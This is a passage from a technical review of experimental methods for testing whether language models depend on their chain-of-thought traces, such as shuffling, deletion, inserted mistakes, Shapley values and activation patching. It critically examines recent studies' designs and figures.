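| No trace | 49.9% |
| Single words in random order | 69.6% |
| Three-word blocks in random order | 78.3% |
| Five-word blocks in random order | 81.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Original trace | 84.2% |

Shuffling the words preserved (69.6 − 49.9) / (84.2 − 49.9) = 57% of the benefit. In other pairings on the same benchmark, the share ranged from 41% to 78%. Keeping three-word blocks intact recovered more than half of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. Hard mathematics problems depended more on local order, and half of the pairings tested on them needed five-word blocks to recover as much.

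Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the words and short phrases in a trace, and much less from the order of its steps. This applies to reading a finished trace. A model may need the result of step 2 to write step 3, but once both results are written, it can use them in any order.

Removing the sentences that declared the answer from the trace had almost no effect, so the model was not just copying a stated conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. These passages are a more neutral control than another question's trace because they are fluent and relevant but contain no reasoning toward a different question's answer.

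In both studies, unrelated or merely topical text couldn't replace a real trace, but the results differ on how much survives shuffling. This may be because Ballon and colleagues shuffled tokens, which can break up long words and numbers, while Wang and Wei shuffled whole words. The kind of trace may also matter. The Ballon traces came from models in reasoning mode and could run to thousands of tokens, with long discussions of options that the model later rejected. Without the order, a reader can't tell which options were rejected. The studies also used different models. Applying both kinds of shuffling to the same traces would help identify the cause.

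### Changing the length but not the reasoning

Most of these controls remove the content and keep the length. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also kept the content and changed the length. They had a model rewrite the steps of correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems at several lengths, and left out the end of each solution so that the tested models could not copy the answer. The short version averaged 19 words and a fuller one about 139. As a control, they padded the short version to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

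| Model | Padded version minus short version | Fuller version minus padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding made little difference to most models, while the fuller version helped all six. The padded text still contains the essential steps, so the model is not left with nonsense, as it is with dots or random tokens. The lengths differ by 20 words, but this is unlikely to explain the results, since about 100 words of padding did so little. Wang and Reid conclude that filler recovers none of the benefit of fuller reasoning. That is slightly too strong for Mistral-7B, which gained a statistically reliable 4.9 points from padding.

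Fuller wording did not help on every task. In two of four models, the longest version lowered accuracy by about four points compared with the short version on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge.

A fluent rewrite may still be unlike anything the tested model would write. In a pilot, a test based on the model's own probabilities rejected the first token of all 335 long rewrites. Wang and Reid therefore also compared traces the models had written themselves. They had 25 models write many traces for each question, then paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long. A judge model had to confirm that both followed the same plan.

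Across all of Qwen3-4B's traces, length correlated with accuracy at −0.25. The correlation almost disappeared when the researchers compared traces with the same plan, which suggests that longer traces were less accurate mainly because the model wrote them when its approach was going badly. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the longer trace in a pair was 0.5 points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 0.0), but 1.9 points more accurate for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). For models without reasoning training, the longer trace was 0.4 points more accurate under one judge and 2.4 points less accurate under another.

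These pairs match the plan but not all of the content, because a longer trace may include extra checks. A labelling model that was not told which answers were correct compared the extra text in each pair. In the DeepSeek family, checks were more common when only the longer trace was right than when only the shorter one was. Restatement and elaboration showed no such difference in any family. The near-zero average for most reasoning models may therefore reflect a mix of extra text that helps and extra text that has no effect or hurts.

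## Removing or altering one to n steps

Truncation cuts a trace at one point and keeps everything before it. To find out which steps matter, an experimenter has to remove or alter particular steps and keep the others. The dose is the number of steps changed, from one to all n steps in the trace, and the experimenter also has to choose which steps to change at each dose. The table shows the main options and their drawbacks.

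| Scheme | What the experimenter removes | Model runs for n steps | Runs for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Each step in turn, with all the others in place | n | 10 |
| Cumulative | One step, then two, then three, in a fixed order | n | 10 |
| Random subsets | R random sets of steps at each size | up to R × n | up to 200 if R is 20 |
| Every subset | Every possible set of steps | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |

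These counts exclude the run with the intact trace and assume one forced answer per edited trace. Sampling 50 continuations after each edit would multiply them by 50. Testing every subset of steps soon becomes impractical, since a 30-step trace has more than a billion subsets.

If every set of k steps is equally likely to be chosen, the average response defined earlier becomes

m(k) = E[(1 / C(n, k)) × Σ Y(S)],

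where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k steps and Y(S), as before, is the response after removing the set S. A random sample of sets gives an estimate of this average.

Removing steps cumulatively from the end of a trace is the same as truncation, while removing them from the start tests whether the conclusion is enough by itself. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the two on correct traces for competition mathematics problems. The last 5% of the steps in traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was always enough for a judge model to give the right answer. When the researchers kept the beginning of a trace instead, the judge needed at least half of the steps to reach 75–85% accuracy. But the last steps of a trace usually state the answer, so the judge may have copied it.

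### A result stated twice

Suppose a ten-step version of the TV trace states the result, 7.2%, in step 5 and again in step 10, and the other eight steps don't affect accuracy. With the whole trace, the model answers correctly in 90% of runs. Deleting only step 5 or only step 10 leaves accuracy at 90%, because the model can still read the result from the other step. Deleting both cuts accuracy to 30%.

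Deleting either of the two statements alone has no effect, so an evaluator who ran only one-at-a-time tests might conclude that the model doesn't use its trace. Deleting both has an effect of 60 points. Cumulative removal also detects this effect, but attributes all of it to whichever statement the experimenter removes second.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out the credit by averaging over all possible orders of removal. Step 5 has an effect of 0 when it goes before step 10 and 60 when it goes after, so its Shapley value is 30. Step 10 also gets 30, and the two values add up to the full 60 points. For step i in general,

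φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the accuracy when the trace contains only the steps in S, |S| is the number of steps in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out step i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S remain after the removal of step i.

A Shapley value can't show by itself that a step is redundant. In the earlier question about two people's births, the model needs both dates. Suppose accuracy is again 90% with both and 30% with neither, but deleting just one also cuts it to 30%. One-at-a-time deletion gives each date an effect of 60 points, twice the total loss when added together. The Shapley values are 30 and 30, exactly as for the repeated result. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter can calculate the interaction:

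accuracy with both − accuracy with only the first − accuracy with only the second + accuracy with neither.

The interaction is 90 − 90 − 90 + 30 = −60 for the repeated result and 90 − 30 − 30 + 30 = +60 for the dates. A negative interaction is a sign of redundancy.

The curve for random subsets also differs between the cases. The table shows the expected accuracy when the experimenter removes k of the ten steps at random.

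| What the answer depends on | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 90% | 84% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 30% |
| Either of two steps | 90% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 62% | 30% |
| Both of two steps | 90% | 78% | 58% | 43% | 34% | 30% |

As more steps are removed or altered, accuracy falls in a straight line if only one step matters, slowly at first if either of two steps is enough, and quickly at first if the model needs both.

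Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of steps, so researchers usually estimate them. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the computation by treating each mathematical expression in a trace as one unit and sampling sets of each size. *SkillShapley* (2026) calculates exact values on small tasks in which an AI agent follows a written procedure. Deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values reduced performance faster than deleting the steps ranked highest by one-at-a-time removal.

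### Single deletions in real traces

Zhai and colleagues deleted 11,549 steps one at a time from correct traces by four reasoning models. Only 205 of the deletions (1.8%) changed the answer. The share ranged from 0% to 8.9% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Zhai and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable.

This doesn't mean a model could do without 90% of the steps at once. Deleting a single step may have no effect because another step contains the same information, or because the model can answer from the question alone. Deleting the whole trace would distinguish between these explanations. In a truncation experiment on the same models, the researchers found that the first step was often enough for a correct answer, but they didn't test the models on the question alone. The models may not have needed even the first step, in which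 case the 1.8% is weak evidence about repetition within the trace.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, scored 16 models using single deletions. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence. The score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). The two statements of 7.2% would have no necessity and high sufficiency, so they would score zero even though the answer depends on them.

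Some of the study's most striking results may come from unreadable answers. On SST-2, where the answer is either positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence of genuine step-by-step reasoning. But a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time, so o4-mini probably gave no usable answer in most of the runs that kept only one sentence of its reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 probably had the same problem, since it scored 3% on SST-2 without a trace. The researchers tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model can't do the task without reasoning, but a score that far below 50% suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

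### Inserting mistakes

An experimenter can also corrupt a step instead of deleting it. This keeps the trace's length and form while testing whether wrong content can change the answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 as "adding mistakes", and used it in their altered TV problem. They showed a language model a few examples of mistaken sentences, had it write new ones, and judged at least 80% of the mistakes it wrote plausible. The tested model then regenerated the rest of each trace after the mistake before answering.

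The dose was how much of the original trace came before the mistake. Lanham and colleagues summarised the results by the area over the match curve, as they had for truncation. That area ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA, and the order of the eight tasks was nearly the same as in the truncation test.

On every task, the area was 0.05 to 0.11 larger with an added mistake than with truncation. Wrong content could do more damage than missing content, but two features of the design could also produce the difference. With truncation, the curve has to reach 100% when the model receives its whole trace, whereas a mistake in the last sentence can still change the answer. The regenerated text also varies at random, so some answers would have changed without any mistake. Regenerating from the same point with the original sentence left in place would show how many.

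An unchanged answer is hard to interpret in this test because the model may have either ignored the mistake or noticed and repaired it. The difference matters to people who read traces for oversight, since a model that repairs a mistake has used the text. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to check the next step as well as the answer.

| What the model does with a wrong number | Next step | Final answer |
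|---|---|---|
| Uses it | Calculates with the wrong number | Usually changes |
| Notices and repairs it | Corrects the number or recalculates it | Stays the same |
| Ignores it | Continues with the original number | Stays the same |

The last two rows can look alike because a model may detect the mistake and write the right number without comment, as in the continuations that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* classifies as silent bypasses. Token probabilities can help distinguish the two cases. If the mistake lowers the probability of the original next step from 99% to 70%, the model has responded to it, even if it writes the same words.

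A wrong trace can override an answer that a model could produce without it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, by Niall Dalton, compares versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at successive stages of its training. The early version had learned from example answers, and the final version had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On ten addition problems, both versions answered correctly from the question alone, but the early version had written a trace that led to a wrong answer. When Dalton gave these traces to both versions, the early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The final version repeated it seven times and recovered the correct answer three times. Ten problems are too few to show that the later training improved error repair.

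A written correction does not always remove a mistake's influence. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they deleted abandoned approaches. They conclude from this that a failed attempt biases the reasoning that follows it, even after the model has switched to another approach.

### Four measures of a step's influence

Several recent measures score each step. They differ in how they alter the step and how they treat the text that follows, so the same step can score high on one measure and zero on another.

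Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed the True Thinking Score to find steps that matter even when earlier text makes them redundant. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, they cut the trace after the step under test and measure the probability of the model's original answer, y*. They repeat this for all four combinations of the step (intact s or altered s′) and the earlier steps (intact C or altered C′). They alter text by adding small random amounts to its numbers.

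necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

True Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Take step 10 of the trace that states 7.2% twice, with invented probabilities for the answer 7.2%:

| | Step 10 intact | Step 10 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 9 intact | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Steps 1 to 9 altered | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Necessity is zero because step 5 still gives the result. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the score is 0.30. A test that used only the intact context would have missed the step.

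Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer. In a later version of the study, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of competition math problems scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters. Some of the low-scoring steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

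A low score may also mean that the experimenter asked for the answer too soon. If step 2 sets up an equation that the model solves in step 6, the model may be unable to answer immediately after step 2, whether or not the equation is correct. All four probabilities are then near zero, and so is the score. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, raise this problem for methods that judge a step by how much progress it makes towards the answer. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

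The pruning results are better evidence that many low-scoring steps are dispensable, because they come from removing several steps at once. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller model on pruned traces, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed at 88%. They report a 66% cut in reasoning length on these problems, but their results table shows a fall from 732 tokens to 488, which is 33%.

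Normalized Logit Difference Decay uses a different response. A logit is the raw score that a network gives to each possible next token, and the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, delete everything after it and calculate

NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|.

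If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means that the margin grew after the corruption. To make models comparable, the researchers first divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's logits, but this divisor cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Dividing by the clean margin puts the models on a common scale, but it can inflate the scores of uncertain answers. For example, a fall from 0.1 to −0.9 gives a score of 1,000.

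Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems each in bracket matching, logic and grade-school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96 on the mathematics problems. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on the logic problems, although it answered 99% of them correctly. The researchers take this to mean that the trace distracts Gemma from an answer it has already computed. Another explanation is possible because the competing token can be any token in the vocabulary. If the full trace makes Gemma more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Therefore", the margin shrinks even if the relative probability of true and false stays the same.

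They also found that the average score peaked 70–85% of the way through the trace, and they describe the steps after this "reasoning horizon" as contributing little or nothing. But the design also deletes every step after the mistake, so the score reflects both the mistake and the missing text.

AttriCoT measures the influence of each step on every later step as well as on the answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one sentence of the question or trace at a time and hold the rest of the text fixed. They then run the text through the model and record the average log probability of the tokens in each remaining step. For step t, they fit the equation

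average log probability of step t = γₜ + Σ βᵢₜ Iᵢ,

where Iᵢ is 1 if the earlier sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient βᵢₜ is the influence of sentence i on step t. One run gives results for all the later steps at once, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences.

To check AttriCoT's coefficients, Wei and colleagues cumulatively removed the sentences that most influenced a step, in order of importance, up to 20% of the earlier text. They measured how far the step's log probability fell. For one 8-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, the area under the resulting curve was 231 with AttriCoT's ranking and 196 with the best version of an earlier method. The comparison is somewhat biased towards AttriCoT, because its coefficients and the check both use log probability, while the earlier method measures changes in the whole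 distribution over next tokens.

The equation adds up the effects of separate sentences, so it can't represent a case in which either of two sentences is enough. Wei and colleagues also tried deleting random pairs, which doubled the number of runs but raised the area only from 231 to 232. The increase may be small because redundant pairs are rare, but a random sample would also miss most of them, and an additive equation couldn't describe them properly. The researchers acknowledge that the linear form is limited and that single deletions are simple.

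The resampling measure in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* needs no edit at all. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stop a trace before and after a step and let the model continue 50 times from each point. The step's advantage is

share of continuations that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step.

In a competition geometry problem, two of the model's self-checks began with nearly the same words, but one had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off.

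Because the model writes all the text, this measure avoids implausible edits. It requires a lot of compute, since a 300-step trace needs about 15,000 continuations. It also compares the step with whatever the model would usually have written in its place. If a model almost always calculates 24% of 30% at a certain point, writing that calculation barely changes its chances of success, so the advantage is close to zero even if the model would fail without the result. Du and colleagues accept this and distinguish advantage from necessity.

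They also asked language models to find the consequential steps by reading the traces. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the estimates allowed. Training a model for the task helped much more with incorrect answers than with correct ones.

The table compares the four measures, with rough costs for a trace of n steps.

| Measure | Change to the step | Later steps | Response | Cost |
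|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Thinking Score | Alters its numbers, in two contexts | Deletes them | Probability of the original answer | 4n forced answers |
| NLDD | Inserts a mistake | Deletes them | Margin of the correct answer | n + 1 runs |
| AttriCoT | Deletes it | Holds them fixed | Log probability of each later step | n runs, plus one per sentence of the question |
| Advantage | Compares it with the model's usual next step | Regenerates them | Share of continuations that reach the original answer | 50(n + 1) continuations |

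For the trace that states 7.2% twice, the True Thinking Score and NLDD would both be high for step 5. For step 10, the True Thinking Score would be moderate and NLDD would be near zero. Under AttriCoT, neither step would have much effect on the answer, though step 5 might make step 10 more likely. The advantage of step 5 would depend on how often the model gets the calculation right, and the advantage of step 10 would be near zero. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

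Li and colleagues alter the model instead of the text. They train a copy of it to stop producing one particular step, then compare how confident the original and the copy are in the answer. Both are given only the text before that step, so no later text can preserve or replace the step's content. But the method needs a separate training run for every step, and the training might damage other abilities. To check for such damage, they tested the altered models on 25 unrelated problems and found similar accuracy whether the targeted step had a high or a low score.

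### Influence on the next step

In Dalton's study of Olmo-3-7B, a step mainly affected the next one. Dalton divided 202 traces for addition problems into 5,598 units, mostly sentences, headings and bullet points. For each unit, he kept the text fixed but stopped all later tokens from attending to that unit. He then measured, in nats, how far the model's predictions shifted at each later unit, where zero means no change. The table includes an intermediate version of the model, which had also been trained on preferences between answers.

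| Version of the model | Shift at the next unit | Shift 11 or more units later |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 0.751 | 0.011 |
| After training on preferences | 1.315 | 0.019 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.424 | 0.022 |

Suppressing a unit affected the next unit more than 60 times as much as it affected distant ones. Units closer to the final answer also had a larger effect on it. For the final version of the model, suppressing a unit in the last fifth of the trace shifted the answer's predictions by 0.489 nats on average, compared with at most 0.107 nats for earlier parts.

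A test that measures only the final answer would therefore give most early steps a score near zero, even if the model used them. The later text, which is held fixed, still contains whatever an early step contributed to it, and this probably explains part of the locality that Dalton found. Column-by-column addition may explain more of it, since each column needs only the carry from the one before. In a proof that returns to an early definition, early steps might have stronger effects on much later ones.

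Final-answer tests that record only the probability of the model's original answer can also miss changes in its predictions. Suppressing late units shifted the model's predictions for the answer, but on average it didn't make the original answer less likely.

Measuring the model's response at the next step as well as at the answer would catch these local effects. A large local effect is still weak evidence that the answer depends on the step, because the change may be only in the wording of the next sentence. The experimenter has to let the model regenerate the rest of the trace to find out whether the change affects the answer.

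Dalton did this on 51 four-digit problems. The model had written down each carry in one unit and usually used it in the next, as in "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)". Suppressing only the unit that used the carry disrupted the corresponding digit of the answer little more than suppressing a random unit did. Suppressing both units had a much larger effect, lowering the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while suppressing a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. The model seems to have been able to get the carry from either unit, as with the repeated 7.2% in a real trace. However, suppressing both units also changed other digits and made the model less likely to finish its answer, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop.

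## Noising and interpolating activations

Dalton's attention experiment changed the network's internal processing without changing the text. An experimenter can also change the activations directly, by varying amounts. This avoids inserting a false sentence into the text, and it works for models whose intermediate steps aren't written as text.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often about 32 in a small model. After each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers that the next layer updates. Each layer's attention mechanism updates a token's activation using the activations of earlier tokens. In the TV problem, attention could carry the 7.2% from the trace to the answer. A 200-token trace in a 32-layer model has 200 × 32 = 6,400 vectors that an experimenter could alter.

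### Three dose scales

One way to set the dose is to add random noise. If h is the original activation, the model continues from

h′ = h + σε,

where every entry of ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The dose is the variance of the noise, σ². In a vector of 4,096 numbers, σ = 0.5 gives noise with a length of about 0.5 × √4,096 = 32. That would swamp an activation of length 20 but would be slight beside one of length 2,000. Activation lengths differ between layers and models, so the noise is easier to interpret as a fraction of the typical length. It also varies from draw to draw, so each dose needs several runs.

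Interpolation moves the activation towards a chosen replacement, r:

h(a) = (1 − a)h + ar.

At a = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at a = 1 it is fully replaced. Values in between may not have a clear meaning. For example, the point halfway between the activations for 24% and 20% may not represent 22%, or any number.

The experimenter can also replace activations completely and vary how many are replaced. The dose can be the number of tokens, layers, attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention mechanism) or directions within a single activation. As with the steps of a trace, the curve depends on the order in which the experimenter replaces them.

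The best-known early use of noise is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They gave GPT models prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the tokens that named the subject, which made the correct answer, "Seattle", less likely. They then restored the original activations at one place at a time to find which ones raised its probability again. Their main experiments used a single noise level, so they did not show how the effect changed with the strength of the noise.

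Such a curve can be misleading because a model is sensitive to only a few of the directions in which its activations can move. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total, and these directions changed with the context. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so only about 1% of its squared length falls where the model is sensitive. A model may therefore tolerate a lot of noise in activations it uses.

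They also tested a formula for the effect of a push of strength α in direction v:

change in the output ≈ (α² / 2) × vᵀGv.

The matrix G describes how sensitive the output is at a given activation, and can be used to predict how much a perturbation changes the output. KL divergence measures this change. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Doubling the perturbation's strength quadruples the predicted change, and the predictions closely matched the observed changes for strengths from 0.3 to 128. For Gaussian noise, the average predicted change is σ²/2 times the sum of G's diagonal entries. A curve plotted against σ therefore starts almost flat even when there is no threshold. Plotting the same results against σ² makes the start of the curve a straight line.

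### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

Interpolation and counting both require a replacement. Suppose the experimenter wants to remove the information at the token "7.2%" in the TV trace.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it may introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything at that position, including the fact that it holds a percentage | A state that the network never produces |
| Mean over many questions | Whatever distinguishes this question from the others | A blend that matches no real question |
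| Resampled from another question | The original content | The other question's content, such as 6% |

Zero is a simple endpoint and is the same for every model. However, most current models rescale each layer's input to a standard length. Interpolating halfway to zero halves the activation but keeps its direction, so after rescaling, the next layer receives almost the same input. The dose-response curve may then stay flat until a is close to 1, whatever the model uses the activation for.

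A mean activation keeps what the questions have in common. Averaging over the same position in many traces keeps more than averaging over all positions, because it preserves the position's usual role. A resampled activation is one the network actually produced, though in another context. Like another question's trace, it can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Averaging the responses over many donor questions reduces this problem, but the replacement still carries information.

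### Removing 1 to 32 directions

*Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) has an unusually clear gradient. Ahtesham and Zhong wanted to find directions in activation space that respond to changes of meaning but not to changes of wording. They trained 256 such directions for each of seven models. They then took pairs of sentences that differed in meaning, for example by a negation or a different quantity. For each pair, they expressed the difference between the final-token activations as a weighted sum of up to 32 of the directions.

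The dose was the number of these directions, m, that they removed from the second sentence's activation, starting with the largest contribution. The response was how far the model's next-token prediction moved back towards its prediction for the first sentence:

R = 1 − KL(first sentence ‖ second sentence after removal) / KL(first sentence ‖ second sentence before removal).

R is 0 if the prediction gets no closer and 1 if it matches exactly. The table shows the median for Mistral-7B over roughly 450 pairs.

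| Directions removed | Chosen directions | Inactive control | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.000 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.001 | −0.007 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

The inactive control used directions outside the chosen 32 and scaled the change to the same length, so the size of the change can't explain the effect. The shuffled control used the chosen directions but exchanged their weights and flipped their signs. A single direction has no other weight to exchange with, and flipping its sign pushes the prediction the wrong way. This probably explains why −0.014 is almost the negative of 0.013.

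All seven models had the same pattern, with effects of 0.074 to 0.290 at 32 directions. Adding the 32 contributions to the first sentence also moved the prediction towards the second, by 0.105 in Mistral.

The first eight directions add 0.071 and the last sixteen add only 0.025, so the curve flattens. But the researchers removed the directions with the largest contributions first, so the curve would flatten even if the effects simply added up. The flattening therefore isn't evidence of a plateau. Removing directions in random order would avoid this problem.

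The effect is also modest, since removing all 32 directions moves Mistral's prediction only an eighth of the way. Using the median also matters, because R divides by the initial difference and becomes extreme when that difference is small. In Falcon3-7B, the mean at 32 directions was negative although the median was 0.169. Finally, the experiment altered one activation at the end of a sentence, so it doesn't measure reliance on reasoning, although its design is a good template for a graded test.

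### Placebo positions

To test reliance on a trace, an experimenter can replace the activations at its tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, did this one layer at a time. Both prompts ended with the correct answer, y, and the response was the fall in its log probability:

trace drop = max(0, log P(y | intact run) − log P(y | trace positions patched)).

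Patching may also do damage that has nothing to do with the trace. As a placebo, the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace and averaged the result over several draws. This gives the control drop. They combined the two in an index for each layer:

index = max(0, trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop).

They set the index to 0 if the two drops totalled less than 0.0001, and kept the denominator at 0.001 or above. The bypass score is 1 minus the index.

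If the trace drop is 0.6 and the control drop is 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Drops of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.5, although patching the trace cuts the answer's probability by 45% in the first case and by 0.3% in the second. The index measures how specific the effect is to the trace positions, so readers also need the drops to judge its size.

The researchers tested eleven models on 20 questions from StrategyQA. The table gives a selection.

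| Model | Index averaged over layers | Share of layers with a positive index |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0% |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that some models bypass a plausible trace, and that training for reasoning matters more than size. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. At least one row of their full results looks wrong, because phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical entries in every column.

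A low average index doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies little on its trace. If a model read its whole trace in only three of 36 layers, with an index of 1 in those layers and 0 in the rest, the average would be 0.083. The researchers also point out that a model may read the trace in early layers and carry the information to other positions, where later patches miss it. That can't easily explain an index of zero in the first layers, before much information could have moved to other positions.

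The choice of placebo can also produce an index of zero. Positions outside the trace include the question, which the answer also depends on. If patching the trace has an effect of 0.5 and patching parts of the question has an effect of 0.6, the index is zero even though both matter. Neutral text added to the prompt would be a better source of placebo positions.

The patches are also doubtful. The researchers took activations from the same positions in the run without reasoning, but that prompt goes straight from the question to the answer line, so it already has the answer at the positions where the trace begins in the longer prompt. Patching in those activations could help the model predict the answer, which would hide a drop. At later positions the shorter prompt has no tokens, and the paper doesn't explain what the researchers used there.

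The individual cases of bypass come from only one model, DialoGPT-large, an older dialogue model from Microsoft. On 20 grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions, its index was zero on five and up to 0.87 on the others. The researchers suggest that the model relies on the worked solution when it initially gives the correct answer a low probability. The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation between the index and the initial log probability is only −0.13.

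In a third test, on common misconceptions, the index was zero for 17 of 20 answers. But the "reasoning" in those prompts was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", so the model had no reasoning to bypass. The StrategyQA prompts contained facts and sub-questions from the dataset. None of the three main tests used traces that the models had written themselves.

### Reasoning steps without text

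Some models do their intermediate work in activations without writing it out. Two methods for building them are Coconut, which feeds the network's final activation back in as the next input, and CODI, which trains a model to compress written reasoning into a few such activations. These latent steps contain no text to delete, so the natural way to test whether the model uses them is to change the activations.

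Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied both methods in versions of GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B with six latent steps. They set one step to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and counted how often the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, 10–20% or more of answers changed in several models, while on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the figure mostly stayed below 10%. The effect also depended on which step was set to zero, and in several cases it peaked in the middle of the sequence.

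The model recomputes the later steps, so these percentages are total effects, and a later step may have restored what the missing step contributed. They count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so they measure reliance on the steps but not whether the steps help.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of replacement mattered. For CODI on Llama3-1B, they compared zero, the overall mean, each step's own mean, and Gaussian noise added to either mean or to the original activation. The same steps had the largest effects with every replacement, although weaker and noisier replacements usually changed fewer answers. This supports the ranking of steps but not any particular percentage of changed answers. The noise strength was fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how the answers would change as noise increased.

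They did vary the dose in a test that resembles truncation, stopping the latent reasoning after one to six steps and asking for the answer. They then plotted the share of questions the model had answered correctly at that step or an earlier one. On CommonsenseQA, the curve typically rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. On mathematics, it often kept rising, in several cases up to the sixth step.

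This curve can't fall, because a question counts as solved once any early answer is right. It would rise even if the model were only guessing. With five options and an independent guess at each step, it would reach 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% after six steps. Real answers at successive steps are not independent guesses, but ordinary accuracy at each step would still be easier to interpret.

The researchers also measured how changing one step affected the model's prediction of the correct answer at each later step. On the mathematics problems, at least 60% of the total influence in models trained to write ordinary traces was between neighbouring steps, which is consistent with the local effects in Dalton's study. Influence in the latent models skipped steps more often. Truncation would therefore be a poor way to identify which latent steps matter, since a late step may depend directly on an early one.

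### Internal states the network never meets

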